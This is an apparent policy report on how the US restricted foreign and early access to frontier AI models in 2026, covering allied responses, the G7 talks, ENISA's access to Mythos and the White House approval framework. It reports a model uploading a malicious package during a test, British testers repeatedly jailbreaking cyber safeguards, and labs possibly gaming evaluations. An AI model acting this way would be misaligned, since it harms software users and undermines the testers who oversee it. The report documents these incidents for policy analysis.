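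Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked for criticism. There is no sign that it has finished the scale, or that the US government or another developer has adopted it. The reporting channel that Anthropic opened alongside the scale does work. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel because anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But the channel pays nothing and accepts only cyber jailbreaks. Most other AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so a researcher who finds one that works on several companies' models may have only Anthropic to report it to.

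## How allied governments responded, and the G7 plan for trusted partners

The June order came three days before President Trump met allied leaders at the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France. The G7 consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the European Union also takes part. Many politicians in the allied countries wanted to depend less on American AI, but their governments wanted the American models back. These governments have since made more progress on regaining access than on reducing their dependence, and little of that progress came from the plan they discussed at the summit.

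### Reactions to the order

The angriest reactions came from politicians outside government. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off, Bracy reports. Fable 5 had been public for less than four days, so hospitals had had little time to become dependent on it.

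Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe was better off without the models because they created cyber risks and had weak safeguards. She also said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

Leaders in office were more careful, since they were about to ask Washington for access. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" and said Europe needed to catch up, The National reports. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the summit that access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer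 ties on AI*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France, the summit's host, discussed options for European access with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Canada published a national AI strategy the same week as the order, promising "new alliances among like-minded countries" so that Canadians would have a choice of AI tools. South Korea and India attended the Evian summit as guests but received no promise of access to American models. Both already had ties to the American technology bloc through Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains that India had joined in February.

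### The plan discussed at Evian

At the opening dinner on 15 June, delegates from several countries asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about exempting "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners using the models. A diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Delegates argued that allies would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Reuters reported that no European bank had access to Mythos at the time.

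Whether countries or companies could join would have made a large difference. If Germany had joined as a country, Anthropic would have had to identify German users, which it had no way of doing, and a Chinese front company registered in Frankfurt might have qualified. If only companies could join, Anthropic could have vetted Deutsche Bank and let its staff in, much as the Commerce Department did with American employers on 26 June. But nobody would have had time to vet every German hospital and water utility, and many of those have weaker defences than a large bank.

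Either version would have ranked allies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* warns that some would get broad access, others limited access, and others none, despite belonging to the Western camp. A similar ranking in the 2025 chip rule had already caused resentment in Poland and Portugal.

The White House made no commitment. An official told Reuters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*). Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, told POLITICO that nobody directly raised the suspension of Anthropic's models at the leaders' lunch with AI executives on 17 June (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026).

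dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) confirms that the leaders agreed no declaration on AI access. News reports differ on whether they agreed a joint statement on AI. They did issue a joint economic statement, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), but it doesn't mention trusted partners or access to models. In its one paragraph on frontier AI, the leaders ask finance ministers and central banks to discuss the opportunities and risks, ask the G7's cyber experts to share more information, and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. Elsewhere, in a passage about energy, they call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions".

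The talks produced more agreement on standards than on access. Macron announced that several democracies would set up a platform to define common standards for frontier models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for an international forum on testing them. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly asked for a US-led coalition with binding safety rules and structured access to advanced models, the German Marshall Fund reports. Mensch objected that American companies could entrench themselves abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". His company competes with theirs, but the risk is real. If allies must meet a standard to get access, whoever writes the standard can favour its own products.

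The plan had no criteria for membership and no body to decide who qualified. It also didn't protect members from losing access, which mattered most to anyone affected by the events of 12 June. It would be unwise for a hospital group to rebuild its security work around a model that Lutnick could withdraw in an afternoon.

### What became of the plan

Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that Macron expected progress on access within weeks. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew its order. This ended the ban from which trusted partners would have been exempt and removed much of the urgency, although foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

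The G7's later work dealt with risk. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about an AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In October, the finance ministers planned tabletop exercises, in which officials rehearse their response to an imagined crisis, but set no date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and their chair issued a statement on the security of frontier AI that mentioned a high-level expert group as an option (春夏冬, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026).

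No foreign government appears to have joined a G7 trusted-partners scheme by December 2026, and there is no sign that the scheme got beyond talks. The United States used the name "trusted partner" for a programme that gives companies early access to unreleased models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most wanted things in corporate America.

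In October, the Trump administration separately dropped its request that developers keep unreleased models from Britain's AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This lets companies share models with the institute but does not require them to. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had still not published its framework for new models, so outsiders could not tell whether it forbade sharing them with other foreign governments.

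### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5

The EU got access to Mythos 5 by negotiating with Anthropic. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to secure access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. It then met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

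According to Digital Watch, Bloomberg reported on 2 June that ENISA was set to receive the model, but the agency could not use it yet. ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on how the agency would keep the model secure, Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports. They also had to settle how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European officials used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. An agency that uses a hosted model to search its own networks for flaws may end up showing those flaws to a foreign company.

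The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 100 days after Bloomberg's report. The June order was in force for 18 of those days, so it explains only part of the delay, even counting the time Anthropic then spent clearing foreign access with Washington.

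OpenAI moved much faster. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. A European agency can therefore get a powerful model quickly when the developer is willing and the US government doesn't object.

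ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither side has disclosed which version of the safeguards ENISA is testing. The agency mostly advises and coordinates national authorities, so its access doesn't directly fix systems in member states' hospitals or power stations.

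The EU's AI Act may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission gained powers on 2 August to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and that a spokesman had promised to use those powers to obtain Mythos if necessary. ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the powers took effect, but the Commission has not said whether the threat made a difference.

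The AI Act is a weaker tool against the US government. It requires companies to evaluate models that they put on the EU market, so the EU has less power over a model that a company keeps out of Europe. If the US government bars Europeans from a model and the EU demands to test it, the developer can't obey both, and an American company would probably obey the US government.

### The July action plan

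The Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity on 7 July, a week after the Commerce Department withdrew the order. European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises three things that bear on access:

- a European blueprint, written with ENISA, to help public bodies and companies obtain advanced models for security work;
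- a secure platform where operators of hospitals, banks and power grids can learn to use AI for defence in simulated networks, due by the end of 2026;
- an EU centre for evaluating models, due to start work in 2027.

The blueprint is guidance, and a Czech hospital that follows it would still need permission from Anthropic or OpenAI to use their models. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) criticises the plan for consisting mostly of recommendations and relying on negotiated access to American models.

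The plan's most immediately useful advice is to start with AI that organisations can already get, including open-source models. Defenders don't have to wait for Mythos, because Anthropic's business customers had used a public model to patch their own software. But GLM-5.2, one of the summer's strongest open-weight models, is Chinese. European organisations that follow this advice may swap dependence on an American company for dependence on a Chinese model, although they could run that model on their own machines.

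### Designs for an access agreement

Researchers and officials have proposed or tried three main forms of cooperation.

| Design | What allies would give | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic working group | Closer alignment with American cybersecurity rules | A chance to settle disputes before Washington cuts off access |
| Coalition of countries that supply the chip industry | Enforcement of shared export controls against rivals | Access on agreed terms and a say in the controls |
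| Bilateral agreement | Testing skills, staff and information | The partner's findings and, if the partner is the United States, perhaps early models |

The German Marshall Fund proposes basing the working group on a cybersecurity agreement that the United States and the EU have promised to pursue, in which each would recognise the other's security approvals. The group would cost little and could start soon, but it probably would not have changed anything on 12 June, when officials went from their first call to Anthropic to a binding letter in about four hours. It would help only if Washington agreed to consult it before acting. It would also leave out Japan, South Korea and Canada.

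A supply-chain coalition would have more bargaining power, because leading chips depend on Dutch machines that print their circuits and on suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The German Marshall Fund argues that existing export-control groups are too large and slow for AI because they need consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia, took four years to exempt the reporting of software flaws from its control on hacking tools. AI Frontiers doubts that the United States can keep restricting models for long while it relies on allies for parts, staff, testing and revenue.

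But carrying out a threat to withhold those parts would be expensive. If the Dutch stopped shipping machines, American AI companies would eventually get fewer chips, but so would European data centres, and Dutch manufacturers would lose some of their best customers. Allies might accept those losses in response to a permanent ban, but Washington knows they would hardly do so over an order that might last 18 days. Greece and Portugal, which have no comparable industry to bargain with, would depend on the Dutch and the Koreans to negotiate for them.

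AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could gain another kind of leverage by hosting American models. Developers are short of computing power, and in May Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. American companies would still have to obey an order from Washington to stop running a model, even on servers in Europe, but the more business they had there, the harder they would lobby against a ban.

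Bilateral agreements are the easiest to reach. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will share information on frontier models, coordinate evaluations and explore exchanging staff. This saves both from repeating the same tests, but neither government can give the other access to Mythos. Only an agreement with the United States could help them get access, and allies that negotiated separately would compete with each other. Britain can offer the help of AISI's testers, but a country with no comparable institute would probably wait longer and get less.

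Any of these agreements would be worth more if it limited how quickly access could end. The United States could, for example, promise vetted allied defenders 30 days' notice before withdrawing a model. If it had evidence that a customer had misused or leaked the model, it could cut off that customer alone without notice. Because a serious jailbreak can spread within hours, officials would object to waiting 30 days, but the developer can tighten a hosted model's filters for everyone in the meantime. A future administration could break the promise, but it would have to do so openly, and customers would know what they had been promised.

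### Whether allies are building their own models

If cutting off allies makes them build rival systems, European spending and contracts since June should begin to show it. Most of the commonly cited examples started too early for the order to have caused them.

The largest is the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package, announced on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Commission proposed two laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, and aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It targets €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade but has not confirmed where the money will come from. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

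By 16 June, Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer, was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. Investors don't usually put together a deal of that size in four days, so the talks had probably begun before the order. Bitter also points to national and European programmes worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the one most relevant to AI, the EU's InvestAI, dates from February 2025.

In June France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, for processing large amounts of data. Its German counterpart also changed supplier. These contracts are some evidence that European security services will leave an American supplier when they have a domestic alternative. However, they are for data-analysis software, and the agencies had probably been planning the change for some time.

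Building a frontier model is much harder because it takes so much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Tripling European capacity in five to seven years means growing by 17% to 25% a year, which is unlikely to close the gap while American companies are expanding too.

The Commission's investment target comes to about $49 billion a year for chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software combined. Meta alone expected to invest $125 billion in 2026, according to AI Frontiers, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral's $3.5 billion would cover less than three months of the rent Anthropic pays xAI. A European developer would buy most of its chips from Nvidia, and Washington controls those exports too.

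The June order covered only one company, so most European customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was easier than building an alternative. AI Frontiers considers GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5 and notes that changing supplier is still fairly cheap because American models are not yet deeply embedded in European public services. A longer ban covering every American developer would give allies a much stronger reason to build their own models.

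The evidence so far suggests that the order strengthened Europe's existing policy of reducing dependence but did not give Europe the means to build a frontier model. Six months is too short to rule out a larger effect, because any governments that decided in July to pay for new data centres would need years to plan and build them.

### Whether allied independence would make AI safer

Some forms of independence would improve safety. If European testers had their own computers, staff and methods, they could find faults that American testers miss and publish them without asking Washington. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a badly configured test. Outside testers might catch such behaviour earlier. A hospital with a backup model is also safer than one that loses its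 security tools whenever a foreign government intervenes, even if the backup is worse.

The effects of a European frontier developer would be more mixed. It would be another competitor with a reason to release models quickly, and its weights would be another target for hackers. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, and if it did the same with one as capable as Mythos, nobody could restore the safeguards that users removed. The United States would also have less influence over how the developer tested its models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. One shared project would at least create fewer competitors and targets than five separate ones.

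The wish to catch up can also weaken safety rules. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded to the June order by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. The Next Web reports that the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act to make European companies more competitive. A European model built under weaker rules might be no safer than the American one it replaced.

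Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, suggests that Europe focus on smaller, more efficient models and question whether closing a gap of a few percentage points justifies a race. Such models would suit Europe's limited computing capacity, and most office work doesn't need anything stronger. They would help defenders less against an attacker with a frontier model, so Europe would still need access to American models for its hardest security work.

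Testing capacity costs far less than a frontier model and doesn't add to the AI race, but Europe has been slow to build that too. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, began doing so in August with a team of 36.

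## How the US government came to choose the first users of new models

Allied governments hoped to join the "trusted partners" who use new American models first, but officials in Washington were choosing these partners mostly out of public view. Until June 2026, US officials tested new models but left developers to choose the customers. Within two months, the White House also had a formal role in choosing them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through the new arrangement.

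### CAISI's agreements and the June executive order

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the public could not see the results. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Officials could now learn before launch what most leading American models could do, but the developers still decided who got them.

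President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Infighting over how strict and how compulsory the scheme should be had delayed it for weeks. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days with each model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), settled on 30. It gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

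1. The government builds a classified set of tests to measure how good a model is at cyber work.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

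The government's 30 days come before the partners get access, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before its public launch. A developer that gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30 would launch 60 days after first handing over the model.

The tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

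The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The NSA has the expertise, but it also breaks into foreign systems, and a model that finds software flaws would help with that work. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days but does not specify them.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or advance clearance for releasing AI models. The disclaimer does not ban licensing, because another clause preserves all powers agencies hold under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's models.

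The order directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It does not mention allied governments or foreign customers.

### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

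A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* partly supports this. Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while writing about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit without assembling a complete attack on its own.

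OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. It publicly described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it just sent officials a list. But according to Quartz (2026), Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government had approved the companies.

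OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. It objected to making this kind of process the default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from defenders and "global partners". It still accepted the request because it saw this as the surest way to a wide release within weeks. According to Axios' source, OpenAI began working with the administration on the launch before the June order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order was probably not its only reason to cooperate.

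On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, and by the next day OpenAI was expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### What changed in 13 days

CAISI tested the model during the talks, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" but did not describe them, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026). CAISI's results are not public either.

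OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Comparing the two cards gives some idea of what happened in between.

| Work on the safeguards | Timing | Did the delay help? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for universal jailbreaks, using 700,000 hours of chip time | Reported by 26 June | Probably not |
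| New classifiers that watch the model's internal activity as it writes | In place by 26 June | No |
| Attacks by four private testing firms | From 3 June, for more than a month | Probably |
| Stricter blocking of cyber requests | First prominent in the July card | Possibly |
| Repairs to jailbreaks that Britain's AISI found | Several rounds, up to the launch | Possibly |
| CAISI's tests | Finished before the launch | Unknown |

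The private firms' testing is the best evidence that the delay improved safety. The firms started on 3 June and worked for more than a month, so they were still finding weaknesses after 26 June, when OpenAI had planned to launch. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before the general release. Without the delay, the model would have been public before some of those weaknesses were fixed. But OpenAI hosts the model and could also have fixed them after a public launch, so the delay gained at most a few days in which attackers could not try them.

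OpenAI also reports in the July card that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The June card's opening summary doesn't include this claim, so OpenAI may have tightened the filters during the preview. But the July figure doesn't compare Sol with the version the 20 companies had, and OpenAI had already warned those companies to expect some refusals.

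Some of the blocked activity is ordinary defensive work, so blocking ten times as much does not mean stopping ten times as many attacks. The monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

OpenAI gives one clear measurement of a repair to its safeguards. With blocking switched off, OpenAI's strongest automated jailbreak let an attacker complete 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking on, the figure was 10% at first and zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The card gives no date for the repair, which OpenAI may have made before the government's request.

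AISI's results are less reassuring, because the British testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber work in every round, often within hours. Some of these let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. The testers could see the filters' decisions as they worked, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. So a determined team could probably still beat the safeguards on the day the restriction ended.

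The July card also shows that the model itself is slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at refusing dangerous biology requests. It gave no unsafe answer to 94.3% of the most severe requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, although other filters also check its answers. The government was concerned about cyber ability, and there is no sign that the delay affected the biology refusals.

The published evidence shows that OpenAI improved its safeguards in June and July, but not how much of the improvement came from waiting. OpenAI could answer much of that question by running the same attacks against the June and July versions and publishing both success rates.

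The delay may also have helped the 20 companies find and fix flaws in their own software, but nobody has published a count. Anthropic had reported that serious open-source flaws took two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, a flaw that a partner reported on the first day of the 13-day delay would still have been open when everyone got the model.

### The Gold Eagle programme

On 17 July CNBC reported that officials were taking over decisions about which organisations could use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the summary of that report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. Quartz (2026) reported that the change was still under way and that a new programme, Gold Eagle, would create a central government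 body to approve partners.

The June order had asked for a clearinghouse, but its job was to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Combining this work with the choice of partners makes some sense, since an office that knows which flaws are still unpatched can judge who most needs the model. But the order called for developers and officials to select the partners together.

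The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this. An official had already objected on 8 July to reports that OpenAI had received permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies decide the timing and scope of a release. This is legally correct, because no statute requires a developer to get approval before launching a model, but it is harder to reconcile with Altman's account of officials approving his customers one at a time.

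### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

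Most of what is public comes from people briefed on that meeting, whom Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) quotes anonymously. They described these terms:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and logs record who does.
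- Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- Officials want to see models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

Each of these has a drawback. The "state of the art" keeps advancing, so a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview could escape review a year later because better ones existed by then. If the limit on employees applies to the developer's own staff, it could slow the people who repair the safeguards, as the June order did when it shut out Anthropic's foreign employees. Testing a nearly finished model shows testers what customers will get, but it leaves little time for repairs that need more training. A developer facing several agencies may not know whose objections it has to satisfy.

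The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. An American company could therefore publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 without going through the process. Based on risk alone, open models would have a stronger case for inclusion than closed ones, because publishing weights is the only form of release that nobody can undo.

The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy. Chinese developers publish strong open models regardless of US policy, and reviewing only American ones would give the Chinese models a further advantage. Nvidia took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, who campaigns for open models, had met Lutnick and President Trump the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. But as open models improve, the government gains less by reviewing only closed ones.

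There is no public list of trusted partners and there are no published criteria for joining. In September, The Information reported that companies wanting to join were still confused about the programme. It is unclear whether a foreign government could qualify. When Axios asked about this in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

### How long foreign customers waited

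Users outside the US have faced little extra delay for models that OpenAI sells to everyone. They appear to have got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the same day as the American public and at most 13 days after the first partners. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, and there appear to be no reports of ordinary customers abroad waiting longer than Americans for the GPT-6 series.

The gap is much wider for Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. The European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in an announcement 76 days after the first US institutions regained access, though the agency may have started somewhat earlier. No public dates appear to exist for when any foreign organisation got access to Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2, so outsiders can't calculate the wait.

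On this evidence, the new system has hardly affected a German online shop, but it may have affected a German power company that wants to search its own control software for flaws. The US government reportedly approves the users of the models that help most with that work.

### The dispute over the new system

The government mainly argues that American systems should be secure before a powerful hacking tool becomes widely available. If a new model can find unnoticed flaws, federal agencies, banks and hospitals should get to check their own systems first. A source close to the GPT-5.6 talks said officials also want to be sure a model this capable has adequate safeguards. Both aims are reasonable, and Altman welcomed government testing as long as the process is "understandable, fair and quick".

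How well the system serves the first aim depends on who is on the list. The order singles out rural hospitals and local utilities, but a preview for 20 companies cannot have reached many of them directly. Most of these hospitals and utilities would also need engineers to act on what the model found. Putting Americans first also has a limit, because foreign companies have to fix some of the flaws in the products American hospitals use.

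Critics on both the left and the right have criticized the secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders cannot learn which companies the framework covers, how officials evaluate a model, or who gets early access. Tech Policy Press contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety rules, where courts and independent experts can check the government's work through some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records.

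Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories might "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. But this does not justify hiding everything else. The NSA could describe in general terms what makes a model covered without revealing the tasks, just as universities publish their pass marks but keep exam questions secret.

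The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case against the arrangement. The centre, a Washington think tank aligned with the Democrats, argues that officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse its Democratic counterpart. They could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The centre offers no evidence that either has happened, but the list of trusted partners is unpublished, so such favouritism would be hard to detect.

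Early access is valuable even if the government chooses companies without political favouritism. A software company that gets a new model two weeks before its competitors can use it for ordinary programming as well as security, unless the terms forbid this. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

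An organisation left off the list has nowhere to appeal. The executive order creates no rights enforceable in court. Because the White House maintains that the companies make the decisions, a bank that officials had quietly rejected might also have no government decision to challenge. It could complain to OpenAI, but the company might not be free to explain why the bank was rejected.

Whether the scheme is voluntary depends on what would happen to a developer that refused, and none has publicly refused since June. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every later model, and OpenAI changed its launch plans within two weeks of a competitor's best products going offline. Ropes & Gray had warned earlier that companies could come to feel obliged to accept review periods and partner lists. OpenAI had already cooperated before the controls,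 so a threat is not the whole explanation, but a company planning its next launch could hardly ignore what happened to Anthropic.

The centre accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do this, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would also help allies, because foreign customers could at least read the conditions under which they might lose access.

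### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that advises on science policy, has proposed two changes that would not need a new scheme. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) starts from the problem that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a technical mistake, no outside expert is in a position to catch it.

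The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint independent assessors from research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Because their contracts restrict outside work, these centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. They also have secure facilities and staff who know the field. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. The extra step would take time and money, which the federation considers manageable.

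This would protect the process from the developers' influence better than from the government's, because the centres rely on federal contracts, some with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. Classified reports would also do little for public confidence, so the government would need to publish at least a summary of what the assessors tested and whether they agreed with the NSA.

The federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. A company that runs a power grid could then see whether it qualified, and Congress or a journalist could ask why a company that plainly met the criteria had been left out. The federation has American infrastructure in mind, but criteria based on function would work equally well for a Danish grid operator if the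 US government let foreign organisations apply.

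## Britain's AI Security Institute and the models it was not shown

In September 2026, Washington's control over early access to models extended to an allied tester as well as allied customers. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first showing it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. AISI could not require the companies to share their models because it works with developers by consent.

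### Forty days in the autumn

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to examine before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the same week.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected partners | Yes |
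| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to vetted partners | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
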